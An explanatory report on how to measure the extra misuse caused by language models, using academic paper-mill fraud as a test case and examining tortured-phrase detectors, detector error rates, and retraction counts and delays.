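# What publisher integrity tools reveal about measuring real-world misuse uplift from language models

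## What misuse uplift means and how scientific publishing is policed

Misuse uplift is the additional misuse that happens because language models exist. A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and then writes new text on request. Most people who use one do ordinary work with it. Some use it for fraud, hacking or worse, and governments and AI developers would like to know how much of that misuse would not have happened otherwise. That amount is a difference:

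*misuse uplift = misuse with language models available − misuse that would have occurred without them*

The first term describes the actual world, so in principle someone could count it. The second is what would have happened if language models had never become available, which researchers can only estimate. Any figure for uplift is therefore at least as uncertain as that estimate.

This framing took shape in the debate over whether developers should release their models for anyone to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) uses the term marginal risk for the risk such models add to what society already faces. A model may give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so does the public internet, so the model's answer alone doesn't show that anyone is in more danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026)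 defines marginal risk in the same counterfactual terms and describes the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with a model and with a baseline such as internet access alone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) applies the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and also holds that showing a model can produce harmful output is not enough to show added risk.

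An uplift study measures what people become able to do, while misuse uplift, as defined above, concerns what they go on to do. Greater ability does not always lead to more misuse. For example, if demand limits how many forgeries are made, a model might let a forger work twice as fast without increasing that number.

The years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 are a poor stand-in for a world without language models, because misuse was already changing. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) found that the yearly number of suspect cancer papers rose roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to language models growth that was already under way. The counterfactual world also lacks whatever help models give to defenders, which Kapoor and colleagues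 ask analysts to take into account, so uplift could in principle be negative.

### Use, involvement and harm

Three other quantities are often mistaken for misuse uplift. One is how much people use models, which includes legitimate use, such as a chemist asking a chatbot to correct the English in an honest paper.

The amount of misuse that involves a model is also different from uplift. Suppose a business that sells fake papers produced 100 a month by hand, and now produces the same 100 with a chatbot. Every paper now involves a model, but uplift is zero if the business would otherwise have carried on as before. Counting involvement can also miss uplift. If a flood of honest, model-assisted manuscripts wears out reviewers, more handmade fraud may get through, and that would be uplift even though no model wrote the fraudulent text. Involvement is also hard to count. *An evaluation framework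 for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that offenders often conceal fraud and that reports do not always specify which model the offenders used.

Harm has to be measured separately, because fraudulent papers vary enormously in their effects. Many go unread. Others mislead researchers who pool published studies to recommend treatments, a danger Cabanac (2022) raises in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*. Cabanac also reports that 712 cancer papers with errors in their genetic sequences had been cited about 17,000 times. Doubling the number of fake papers need not double the harm, since one influential fabrication can do more harm than hundreds of obscure ones.

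*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count of publicly reported incidents mixes at least three factors: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. A rising count might reflect a change in any of them. The paper proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, which helps show whether use is becoming more dangerous but not how much of the harm would have happened anyway.

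### Why look at scientific publishing

Academic fraud is a useful test case for these problems. It is common enough to yield statistics, whereas biological attacks are so rare that researchers studying them rely on trials with volunteers. It is also public, because a fraudulent paper is worthless to its buyer unless it appears in a journal, and the paper usually stays available even after retraction. Researchers can therefore run a new detector over decades of papers, including those from before language models, which they can seldom do with phishing emails or break-ins. Fraudulent papers do real damage, but they are far less dangerous than the weapons and cyberattacks that worry governments most, so investigators can discuss examples and methods fairly openly.

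An author submits a manuscript to a journal, and an editor decides whether to send it to other researchers in the field for peer review. The reviewers recommend acceptance, changes or rejection, and the editor makes the final decision after one or more rounds of revision. Once the journal publishes the paper, databases such as Scopus and Web of Science list it, and the author can put it on a CV.

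Peer reviewers mostly assume that the reported work took place. When doubts arise after publication, the journal can print a correction or an expression of concern, which warns readers about a possible problem. The strongest step is a formal notice called a retraction. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body for journals, says a retraction alerts readers to content so seriously flawed or erroneous that they cannot rely on its findings. This definition, quoted in the publisher MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record*, covers honest mistakes as well as fraud.

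COPE's 2025 guidelines widened the grounds for retraction, which now include fraud, fictitious authorship and undisclosed involvement of AI, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A paper reporting a fabricated experiment can therefore receive the same kind of notice as a sound paper that used a chatbot without declaring it. Publishers also retract papers in batches of hundreds or thousands, which can include work by authors who had no part in the fraud. COPE recommends offering these authors a fresh review before the notices appear.

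### What paper mills sell

Much of the fraud is commercial. A paper mill is a business that produces or sells manuscripts, authorship or acceptance to researchers. According to COPE (2020), a mill may also submit the article itself and sell authorship only after a journal accepts it.

The trade is easy to observe because the mills advertise. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements that seven businesses in seven countries had posted on websites and on the messaging service Telegram. The usual product is a numbered place in a paper's list of authors. The median price was $788 for first place and $420 for fifth, and first places ranged from $57 to $5,631. Nearly two thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, which suggests that customers are paying for a publication their employer will count. One Indian business also offered textbook authorship, patents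 and a national award.

Paper mills' customers are researchers who need publications to graduate, win promotion or attract funding. Some have neither research training nor money for research. Retraction Watch's *Buying a first author slot* describes a March 2024 advertisement from an Iraqi mill. The mill offered author slots, for $350 to $600, on a paper about solar energy storage that had supposedly already passed revision at a Springer Nature journal. That September, the journal published a paper with the same title.

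Such matches are strong evidence about single papers, but the dataset cannot be used to estimate the size of the trade. Richardson and colleagues chose the businesses informally, partly because their advertisements were easy to process. The sample contains no mill based in China or Iran, both major centres of the trade, and an advertisement does not show that anyone bought the authorship place. Prices are also unreliable evidence of uplift. At the Indian mill, the median price of first authorship on a textbook fell from about $180 to about $84 between June and December 2022. Cheap machine-written text is a poor explanation for the fall because ChatGPT was not released until 30 November.

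The advertisements show that writing is just one part of the service. Mills also find customers and steer papers through review, and Scancar and colleagues note that mills may bribe editors. Brian Perron, a professor of social work who has written about the industry, told Retraction Watch that mills are probably handing the writing to AI while still managing the route to publication. Cheaper text could quickly increase a mill's output if writing is the main limit, but would raise its profits more than its output if the limit is getting past editors. The size of the uplift depends heavily on which limit applies, and we can't determine that from text alone.

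### Who looks for fraud

Publishers employ research integrity staff and increasingly screen manuscripts with software. Scancar and colleagues report that three journals have built their detector into the submission process. Human editors make the final decision, and the journals do not tell authors about flags, so that mills cannot learn to avoid the detector. *New research paper highlights key questions to tackle the growing threat*, from the publishers' association STM, describes United2Act, an initiative against paper mills that STM runs with COPE. Much of what publishers catch at submission never becomes public, and a mill can send the same manuscript elsewhere. The counts that outsiders can check are therefore mostly of published papers.

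Independent investigators, often called sleuths, do much of the checking after publication, and many are unpaid. Some look for duplicated images, others for impossible genetic sequences. Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, runs the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches the literature daily for suspicious wording, including "tortured phrases", the nonsensical substitutes for technical terms that paraphrasing software leaves behind. Investigators post their findings on PubPeer, a public forum for comments on published papers, and report them to journals. Retraction Watch, a non-profit news site, covers the cases and maintains a database of retractions and the reasons for them. Its staff apply the "Paper Mill" tag based on their reading of the publisher's notice, and publishers do not all investigate to the same standard.

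### From misuse to recorded cases

Between a fraudulent paper and an entry in one of these records lie several steps, and papers drop out at each. The following relation sets them out:

*recorded cases = misuse × share leaving a known trace × share of traces detected × share recorded so far + false positives*

Misuse here means the true number of fraudulent papers published in some period. A trace is an observable mark that misuse or model use leaves in a text, a record or a count. A trace is "known" if investigators have learned to look for it, so a paper can contain many oddities but no known traces. The share of traces detected depends on effort and access, so a search of only titles and abstracts will miss a mark in the reference list.

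The share of fraudulent papers recorded so far depends on which record is used and when it is checked. By October 2021, Cabanac and colleagues had flagged 2,225 papers, of which 602 had comments on PubPeer. The same team had found 262 papers containing text from programs that generate grammatical nonsense, and publishers had not retracted 197 of these, although they had been in print for years. After the team reported them, several publishers issued retractions within months, which raised the retraction count without any change in the number of fraudulent papers.

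False positives are genuine papers that end up in the record by mistake. They are an added term because their number depends on how many genuine papers someone screens, so it can grow with the literature even if fraud does not.

Recorded cases of misuse can fall while misuse grows. Suppose paper mills publish 1,000 fraudulent papers in one year and 2,000 in a later year. Half of the papers from the first year carry a known trace, but the mills then change their methods, and only 20% of the later papers do. Papers with a trace fall from 500 to 400. If investigators detect the same share of traces in both years, and journals record the same share of those, recorded cases also fall by a fifth (ignoring false positives), although misuse has doubled.

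Anyone who knew that the share had dropped to 20% could divide 400 by 0.2 and recover the 2,000. But the share is itself a guess, because nobody has found the papers without a known trace. The corrected figures also would not give the uplift. If the mills would have grown to 1,600 papers without language models, uplift in the later year is 2,000 minus 1,600, or 400, and even perfect detection could not reveal the 1,600.

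Mengesha and colleagues suggest comparing trends, since a bias that stays constant over time cancels out when periods are compared. This is sensible for many harms but less reliable here, because language models may change the traces that investigators rely on. Mengesha and colleagues also treat recorded incidents as a lower bound on true harm, which holds as long as the records are accurate. A list of papers that software has flagged as suspicious may include legitimate ones, so its length is not necessarily a lower bound.

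### Flags and their errors

Such a mark, called a flag, does not establish misconduct. A detector's sensitivity is the share of fraudulent papers it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers it does not flag. How likely a flagged paper is to be fraudulent depends on both figures and on prevalence, the true share of screened papers that are fraudulent.

Scancar and colleagues trained their detector on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers. In a first test, it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%. Those rates give the following results for 10,000 papers at two assumed levels of prevalence.

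| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent papers | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent papers flagged | 870 | 87 |
| Genuine papers | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Genuine papers flagged | 360 | 396 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 29% | 82% |

The first column matches Scancar and colleagues' estimate that about 30% of flags would be wrong if a tenth of cancer papers came from mills. In the second column, the same detector mostly flags papers by honest authors. Small changes in specificity also matter. The detector reached 99% specificity on a second set of papers, and at that rate only about 9% of flags in the first column would be wrong.

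The 87% sensitivity figure needs more caution than it usually gets, because researchers can test a detector only on fraud that somebody has already identified. Sensitivity could be much lower for new kinds of fraud, and tests on old cases would not reveal the difference. This limitation matters when interpreting the detector's results after 2022, when the long rise in flagged cancer papers levelled off. Scancar and colleagues offer three possible reasons: publishers and researchers may have been fighting back successfully; as AI tools spread, mills may have moved to new templates that the detector is less likely to catch; or PubMed, the biomedical database they searched, may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Only the first explanation implies that misuse fell, but the curve of flagged papers would look much the same in all three cases.

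## Tortured phrases: detecting text altered by paraphrasing software

A plagiarism checker compares a manuscript with earlier texts and reports the strings of words that match. Anyone who wants to pass off a copied paragraph as new has to change the wording. A text spinner does this automatically by replacing words with synonyms from a thesaurus and sometimes rearranging the sentence. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (Martel, Lentschat and Labbé, 2024) gives an example in which "The cat is eating its food" might become "The feline is savoring its meal". The sentence still makes sense, but the checker no longer finds a match.

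Spinners distort technical terms more because the meaning of a term belongs to the whole phrase. "Random forest" is the name of a machine-learning method, but a spinner replaces each word separately and may produce "arbitrary timberland". "Naïve Bayes", another method, becomes "gullible Bayes", and "ant colony" becomes "subterranean insect province".

One term can produce many tortured phrases. For "signal to noise", *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) lists five words that appear in the first position and three in the last, counting the originals. Of the 15 possible combinations, 14 are wrong. But the same wrong combinations recur because spinners draw on a fairly fixed vocabulary. Martel and colleagues cite earlier research which found that about 94% of that vocabulary is not regularly changed. This repetition lets investigators search for spun text with a simple list.

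### How the pattern came to light

Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov found the first phrases by chance while reading recent papers, then used them to find more papers and more phrases. On 25 May 2021 they searched Dimensions, a large database of scholarly publications, for the 30 phrases they knew. The journal with the most matches was *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, published by Elsevier. Its median time to accept a paper had fallen from 161 days in the volumes of 2018 to 2020 to 25 days in those of early 2021, and dozens of papers shared almost the same dates of submission, revision and acceptance. Both patterns suggested that the journal's review process had broken down.

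At first the team suspected language models. To test this, they took 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted within 30 days and ran them through a detector for text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The detector gives each text a score from 0 to 1, and 81% of the abstracts scored at least 0.9. Only 3% of about 139,000 abstracts from papers that Elsevier published in 2021 scored that high.

The control tests made this result harder to interpret. None of 50 abstracts from well-regarded mathematics journals scored 0.9 or more, but 20% did after the team used Google Translate to put them into Chinese and back into English. So did 36% of another 50 abstracts translated from Chinese. An honest author who used translation software could therefore get a high score. One paper on heart-valve patients contained a garbled copy of an electronics website's description of a water-leak detector. The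 original description scored about 4% and the garbled copy 88%.

The team also found websites that rewrite text for free and produce large numbers of tortured phrases. They concluded that some authors had padded their manuscripts with such text.

### How the Screener works

The Problematic Paper Screener, which Cabanac's team set up in February 2021, made this search routine. It starts from a list of "fingerprints", mostly known tortured phrases. According to the Screener's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a fingerprint can match three words anywhere within a window of five, so an extra word in the middle does not hide the phrase. Other fingerprints require a combination, such as "profound learning" in a paper that also contains "deep learning".

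The software submits these queries to Dimensions, covering about 130 million papers every week (Cabanac, 2025, *Problematic Paper Screener*), and new candidates appear daily. A single match is weak evidence because an honest author might also write a phrase like "enormous information", a tortured version of "big data". Dimensions also ignores punctuation, so two words on either side of a full stop can look like a phrase. The Screener therefore lists a paper only if it contains at least five tortured phrases, or at least one so obvious that an innocent origin is unlikely, such as "sign to clamor".

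With this threshold, the Problematic Paper Screener's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector* page, updated in June 2026, shows only 3% of the papers with any match. Cabanac put the number of papers with five or more phrases at nearly 19,000 in January 2025. Together, these figures would imply that roughly 600,000 papers have at least one. Many of those presumably matched for innocent reasons. In some, the author will have run only a paragraph through paraphrasing software, or corrected most of the altered phrases by hand.

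People then read the listed papers and classify them as problematic or genuine. This step is necessary because a genuine paper may quote tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025), an article about spun text in research on data visualisation, quotes so many that its author expected the Screener to flag it. Reading takes time. *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022) reports that in October 2021 users had confirmed 744 of the 2,088 suspects from all the site's detectors, and 1,344 had yet to be assessed.

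Readers who find a new phrase in a suspect paper can propose it, and the administrators add those likely to cause few false alarms. The next search then catches papers, including old ones, that the previous search missed. *Year after year* (2023), a study of computer science conferences, reports that the list had about 4,000 phrases by late 2023. It had 6,545 when Clausse, Badalova and colleagues described it in *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025).

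| Date of count | Phrases on the list | Papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 276 | 1,694 |
| October 2023 | about 4,000 | 11,945 |
| Early 2025 | 6,545 | 18,582 |

The number of flagged papers grew elevenfold in a little over three years, while the list of tortured phrases grew 24-fold. Some of the newly flagged papers were published during that time, and others were already in print. The totals don't separate the two, so this growth doesn't measure how fast the use of paraphrasing software grew.

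### How often it is wrong

The most direct test of the Screener compares it with a second detector. In *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector*, Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues describe a program that searches the text of articles for the fingerprints, instead of sending queries to Dimensions as the Screener does. It uses regular expressions, a notation for patterns of characters. They ran it on articles published from 2020 to 2022 by Hindawi, an open-access publisher now owned by Wiley. Paper mills manipulated Hindawi's journals on a large scale in those years.

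The new program flagged 2,455 articles. The Screener had flagged 3,371, and 1,948 were on both lists. The reported overlap of 58% is the share of the Screener's articles that the program also flagged. The Screener had flagged 79% of the program's articles.

The team then checked the top 200 results by hand. In 100 of them, both detectors had found the same listed expressions. Another 48 were false positives, caused by the way Dimensions indexes special characters and figures or by faults in the Screener's queries. The remaining 52 were articles that the program had missed, partly because it skips figures, tables and references. The 200 were not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

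Both detectors also rely on the same list of phrases. Agreement between them shows that the search works, but both would miss a spun paper whose phrases aren't on the list. A "true positive" here is an article that contains the expressions, whether or not anyone committed fraud. The test therefore doesn't give the Screener's sensitivity or specificity for fraudulent papers, and it can't be used to calculate the total number of spun papers.

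Co-authorship patterns give some support for the link with fraud. Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises*, looked for the pattern that selling author places should produce, in which junior researchers have many papers and their co-authors are mostly strangers to one another. Researchers connected to networks with this pattern had links to 37% of the papers that the Screener had flagged for tortured phrases or for citing retracted work, which is a substantial share for a method that ignores wording. The other 63% may come from mills that the method missed, or from individual plagiarists who used a free paraphrasing website.

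Accuracy also depends on the field. Clausse, Badalova and colleagues tried to extend the Screener to the social sciences. They took names with abbreviations from two social science thesauri, ran them through SpinBot, a widely used spinner, and kept the 121 results that no longer fitted their abbreviations. For instance, SpinBot turned "World Trade Organization (WTO)" into "World Exchange Association (WTO)". Searches for these and for 42 phrases already on the list matched 650 documents. The team removed irrelevant and inaccessible documents, read the rest, and found 26 that were problematic.

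A broader search of a German social science repository worked less well. Software flagged 9,322 documents for mismatched abbreviations, but most of the 5,048 that the team had checked were false alarms. Many were translations, such as the English name of France's CNRS followed by its French initials. Social science vocabulary is also less standardised than engineering vocabulary. For example, "internal war" looks like a spun version of "civil war" but is a genuine term.

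Martel and colleagues tried to find unlisted tortured phrases with a language model. They hid words in a sentence one at a time and had SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, predict them. If the model gave the actual word a low probability, they treated the phrase around it as suspect. The best version had a recall of 0.87, so it found 87% of the tortured phrases in the test sentences. Its precision was 0.61, so 39% of the phrases it marked, including "brain tumor", were not tortured. Precision would be lower in ordinary papers because the test set was full of spun text, so the method was a way to suggest candidates to experts. *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism* (2025) proposes a way to restore the original terms as well as find the phrases.

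### The Sage correction

In February 2022 the *Journal of X-Ray Science and Technology*, which belongs to the publisher Sage, published a paper on detecting plaques in coronary arteries. The authors wrote "cardiovascular breakdown" for heart failure, "attractive resonance" for magnetic resonance, and "dreariness and mortality" for morbidity and mortality. Cabanac reported the paper on PubPeer in March 2025, and Sage retracted it that October. According to the retraction notice, tortured phrases can indicate that someone used a large language model to hide unattributed text from plagiarism checks.

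Cabanac objected on PubPeer that the phrases come from text spinners. His team had reproduced phrases from the paper with SpinBot but could not reproduce them with language models. ChatGPT also came out nine months after the paper. Retraction Watch's *Correction to a retraction highlights tortured phrases have been around longer* reported on 18 February that Sage had corrected the notice in January 2026 and acknowledged naming the wrong source.

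GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was already available in 2021, so the date alone does not rule out a language model. The successful reproduction is better evidence, because it shows that a cheap and common tool makes exactly these mistakes. The failed attempt with language models is weaker evidence, since another model or a different instruction might have given another result. Cabanac thinks language models could one day produce tortured phrases if enough contaminated papers enter the literature, though he knows of no case so far.

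Authors often tell investigators that the phrases are a matter of regional or personal style. This is hard to believe when they cite papers that use the standard terms. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* also rejects the idea that the phrases come from writing in a second language.

Sage's mistake was easy to make. Cabanac's own team had suspected language models in 2021, and the introduction printed above his 2025 article describes the phrases as "spawned by AI". An analyst measuring misuse uplift who took the first version of the notice at face value would count the paper as misuse of a language model. If the analyst applied the same reasoning to the whole Screener, they would attribute more than 18,000 papers, some of them over a decade old, to language models.

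A trace can measure a tool's effect only if that tool produces it and other tools rarely do. Researchers can check this by running genuine text through each candidate tool, as Clausse and colleagues did with SpinBot. The GPT-2 detector did not meet the second condition, because it also flagged machine-translated text. Tortured phrases meet it much better, but they are evidence of spinners rather than language models.

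### Counts by year, before and after ChatGPT

If fraudsters moved from spinners to chatbots, the number of newly published papers with tortured phrases should have fallen after November 2022. The Screener sorts its results by year of publication, and several studies report some of the yearly counts.

Tortured phrases appeared in papers long before ChatGPT. *Year after year* counted 3,848 conference papers published between 2008 and 2023 that contained five or more of them. *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de fake science*, a French presentation with figures from October 2023, reported that about 3 in 10,000 papers published in 2021 were flagged. The number of flags at Hindawi was highest from 2020 to 2022.

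Tortured phrases also kept appearing after ChatGPT's release. Martel and colleagues report that 1,278 of the 11,945 papers flagged by 13 October 2023 had appeared that year. At that pace, 2023 would have ended with about 1,600, before counting late additions. The social science searches found problematic documents from as late as 2024. Spinners clearly did not disappear, but these figures are too patchy to show whether the yearly count fell, and they come from searches made at different times with different lists.

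The 2023 figure would be a poor test in any case, because review and publication take months and many papers that appeared in 2023 were written before ChatGPT was released. The effect of a switch would be easier to see in papers from 2024 onwards.

Even a clear fall in tortured phrases could reflect less fraud, new methods or late indexing, as could the levelling-off in Scancar and colleagues' flagged cancer papers. Here the new method would most likely be a chatbot that paraphrases copied text. Martel and colleagues note that language models may do this better than spinners, and Porter and McIntosh expect textual signs of fraud to become harder to detect as mills' technology improves. Spinners may have improved too, since Martel and colleagues attribute the crudest substitutions to the first generation of them. In either case, the phrases would disappear while the copying continued.

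Recent years also look cleaner than they are because new phrases take time to reach the Screener's list. People have had years to report odd wording in a paper from 2021, but little time to report it in a paper from last month. This effect and late indexing should both shrink if researchers repeat the search later, which makes delay the easiest explanation to test. Researchers could freeze the list as it stood in, say, 2021, apply it to every year of publication, and repeat the count a year or two later. Every year would then be searched for the same phrases, though the search would still miss any new vocabulary that spinners had adopted.

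Publishers have begun to use the fingerprints. The Screener's administrators list the STM Integrity Hub, a screening service shared by publishers, as a user since April 2023, and Wiley and Springer Nature adopted the fingerprints later. A journal that rejects spun manuscripts on arrival will publish fewer of them, even if mills submit as many as before.

The flagged papers are also concentrated by publisher and country. Hindawi's 3,371 articles from three years make up nearly a fifth of all the papers the Screener had flagged by early 2025, and 68% of the flagged papers from 2021 had authors in India. A clean-up at one publisher, or a change in one country's promotion rules, could therefore change the overall trend even if chatbots had no effect. Mass retractions, such as the nearly 100 conference papers that IOP Publishing withdrew in 2026 according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’*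 (2026), do not affect the trend in this way because they do not change the year in which a paper appeared.

A second detector would help only if it relied on different evidence. The cancer detector that Scancar and colleagues built also depends on wording, so mills that rewrite their texts with a chatbot could escape both detectors. Co-authorship patterns are more useful because they don't depend on wording. If the networks that Porter and McIntosh describe kept publishing at the same rate while tortured phrases disappeared from their papers, the mills probably switched tools. A decline in fraud would be more plausible if the networks shrank as well.

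Even if researchers established that mills had switched to chatbots, uplift would include only the papers that a free spinner could not have got into print. The Screener's results suggest that this number was once low at careless journals, where reviewers and editors accepted thousands of papers containing tortured phrases such as "counterfeit consciousness". It may have risen since, because the more journals reject these phrases automatically, the more a mill gains from replacing its spinner with a chatbot that leaves none.

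## Retractions: what the records count and how late they come

A retraction looks like firmer evidence of misuse than a flag for tortured phrases, which is only a suspicion, because a publisher has decided to retract the paper, usually after some investigation. Researchers who count retractions mostly use the Retraction Watch Database. Crossref, the organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly publications, acquired the database in 2023 and made it freely available. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) reports that it held 67,264 records in September 2026.

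Each record lists a paper, its authors and their institutions, the dates of publication and retraction, and one or more reasons. The reasons come from a fixed list of 111 codes, which Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, merged into broader categories to compare publishers. Some codes are narrow, such as "Plagiarism of Image". Others describe only a procedure, such as an investigation by the journal, and one code is for "Euphemisms for Plagiarism". Because a record can have several codes, the percentages for different reasons add up to more than 100. The database also includes expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements, which made up about 6% of the records that Oppenlaender collected for ten publishers.

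### How one publisher can dominate a year

Analysts can count retractions by the year of the notice or by the year the paper was published, and the two counts measure different things. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Academic Integrity*, used a separate database compiled from journal websites and found a record of over 14,000 retraction notices in 2023, then over 10,000 in 2024 and over 9,000 in 2025. Counted by year of publication, retractions peak in 2022, with about 12,000 of that year's articles retracted so far.

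Mass retractions at Hindawi explain the peak in notices better than language models do, although the peak came in the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Investigations into paper mills' work in Hindawi's journals led to these retractions in 2022 and 2023. Oppenlaender counts 11,486 Hindawi retractions in all, roughly as many as all publishers together issued in 2024. About 90% of the notices cite the involvement of a third party, and 77% cite concerns about peer review. The median time from publication to retraction for these Hindawi papers was 480 days. At that pace, a paper retracted on the last day of 2023 would have appeared in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

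The fall in notices since 2023 is just as hard to interpret. It may mean only that Hindawi's clean-up was ending.

Oppenlaender's comparison of ten publishers covers papers and retractions from 1997 to early 2026:

| Publisher | Retractions | Retractions per 10,000 papers | Median delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.0 | 480 |
| IEEE | 10,094 | 17.7 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.1 | 643 |
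| Elsevier | 6,520 | 4.0 | 558 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.2 | 940 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.5 | 758 |
| IOS Press | 1,671 | 283.8 | 651 |
| SAGE | 1,217 | 5.5 | 818 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| ACM | 354 | 5.7 | 189 |

Hindawi published less than 1% of these publishers' papers but accounts for a quarter of their retractions, and its retraction rate is 80 times Elsevier's. Some of that gap reflects real fraud, since paper mills targeted Hindawi heavily, but it also reflects how thoroughly each company looked for problems and how readily it acted on what it found. The database has no information that would separate these causes.

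A moderate retraction rate can reveal little about a publisher. ACM, a professional society for computing, has 5.7 retractions per 10,000 papers, which looks ordinary next to the others, but 98% of them come from one incident in 2021, when it retracted the papers of two conferences. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and it keeps an archive of removed works that outsiders cannot check. It has no recorded retractions for plagiarism, the stated reason for 30% of Springer Nature's, although some ACM papers have very probably been plagiarised.

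### The same papers, eleven weeks apart

The clearest evidence that retractions measure enforcement comes from IEEE, an engineering society that publishes about 350,000 conference papers a year. Anna Abalkina and colleagues collected advertisements for authorship places on 4,407 conference papers and found that 2,062 of the titles exactly or nearly matched papers that IEEE later published. By mid-August 2026, IEEE had retracted only 66 of those papers, according to a Chinese news report, 李 (2026), *数百条通过广告购买的论文最终刊发*.

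In late October, IEEE retracted 1,417 papers at once, which research integrity specialists called the largest single batch ever, 王 (2026) reported in *创纪录的撤稿*. By early November, 1,622 papers from Abalkina's list had been retracted, and the share of the list retracted had risen from 3% to 79% in eleven weeks. The share rose because outsiders had published the list and IEEE had acted on it, while the amount of fraud behind the papers stayed the same.

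The October batch also distorts IEEE's yearly totals. The society retracted 1,700 papers in 2025 and nearly 3,000 in 2026 up to early November. Without the batch, the 2026 figure would be about 1,600, close to the 2025 total. According to Research Information's *IEEE retracts approximately 1,400 papers following integrity review*, IEEE stresses that the affected papers make up less than 0.06% of its conference output over six years. That percentage is a poor measure of fraud at the conferences, because Abalkina's team could match papers only to advertisements it had found, and sellers often delete theirs within weeks or months.

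IEEE's median delay of 41 days needs similar caution because it covers only papers that IEEE had already retracted by February 2026, and the list behind the October batch goes back to 2021. Oppenlaender takes the figure as evidence that large-scale retraction can be quick, but a publisher that acts at once on some papers and ignores the rest will also have a short median delay until it starts retracting the others.

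### From suspicion to retraction

By early 2025, publishers had retracted about 2,900 of the roughly 18,000 papers flagged for tortured phrases, or 16%. Some of the rest may be legitimate, but all of them had met the Screener's threshold, and it is unlikely that five in six flagged papers were false alarms. Publishers had probably either not examined most of the unretracted papers or examined them without acting.

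Some venues retract flagged papers much faster than others. According to what appears to be the Problematic Paper Screener's own tally in June 2026, Elsevier had retracted 388 of 409 flagged papers in *Microprocessors and Microsystems*, the journal where Cabanac's team first found the phrases in large numbers. Springer Nature had retracted 4 of 489 in its series *Lecture Notes in Electrical Engineering*. An analyst who used only retractions would conclude that the journal had a serious problem and the series had almost none.

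Even publishers that do retract papers may take years to do so. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing had retracted nearly 100 conference papers for tortured phrases. One of them, published in 2020, called smart grids "savvy lattices" and smart homes "shrewd homes". It had stood for about six years without a warning.

IOP had known about such papers for most of that time. In February 2022, it retracted 350 papers from two 2021 conference proceedings, a case that Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts 350 papers at once* (2022) linked to the discovery of tortured phrases. Later that year, it began retracting another 494 that a paper mill had probably produced or sold. Of those, 21 came from the same series as the "savvy lattices" paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Physics publisher retracting nearly 500 likely paper mill papers*. So the same publisher took about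 one year to retract some papers and six to retract others, for much the same kind of fraud. A chart of notices by year would also place the latest batch almost four years after ChatGPT's release, although a paper from 2020 could not have been written with ChatGPT's help.

Outside pressure does not always speed up retractions. Web of Science put the Taylor & Francis journal *Bioengineered* on hold in 2024 and delisted it in May 2025. The journal retracted 119 papers in October 2026 and is still investigating, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Simple corrections can also be slow. A Springer Nature journal had still not removed an invented citation after a year, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

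### Correcting for delay

Retraction delay matters for measuring misuse uplift because the papers of most interest are the most recent. The earliest papers that could have been written with ChatGPT are about four years old. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports a mean delay of 918 days, or two and a half years, for 15,461 retracted articles published between 2012 and 2021. The longest delay was almost 12 years. At PLoS, the median delay is 1,568 days, so a paper from December 2022 would not reach it until March 2027.

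These averages are probably too low, because they include only papers that publishers have already retracted. If a journal retracts a 2021 paper in 2030, that nine-year delay is missing from today's data, which include only the shorter delays of 2021 papers already retracted. The bias is worst for recent papers. Every retraction of a 2025 paper has so far come within two years, because two years have not yet passed.

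The usual correction starts from older papers, for which most retractions have already arrived, and asks what share came by a given age. The analyst then divides the number observed for recent papers by that share:

*eventual retractions ≈ retractions so far ÷ share that normally arrives by this age*

Suppose 30% of the retractions a year's papers eventually receive come within two years of publication. If publishers have retracted 300 papers from a more recent year after two years, the estimated eventual total is 300 ÷ 0.3, or 1,000, with 700 still to come. The estimate is less reliable for younger papers. If only 3% of retractions come within six months, 30 retractions at that age would imply a total of 1,000, but ten more, perhaps from one alert editor, would raise the estimate to more than 1,300.

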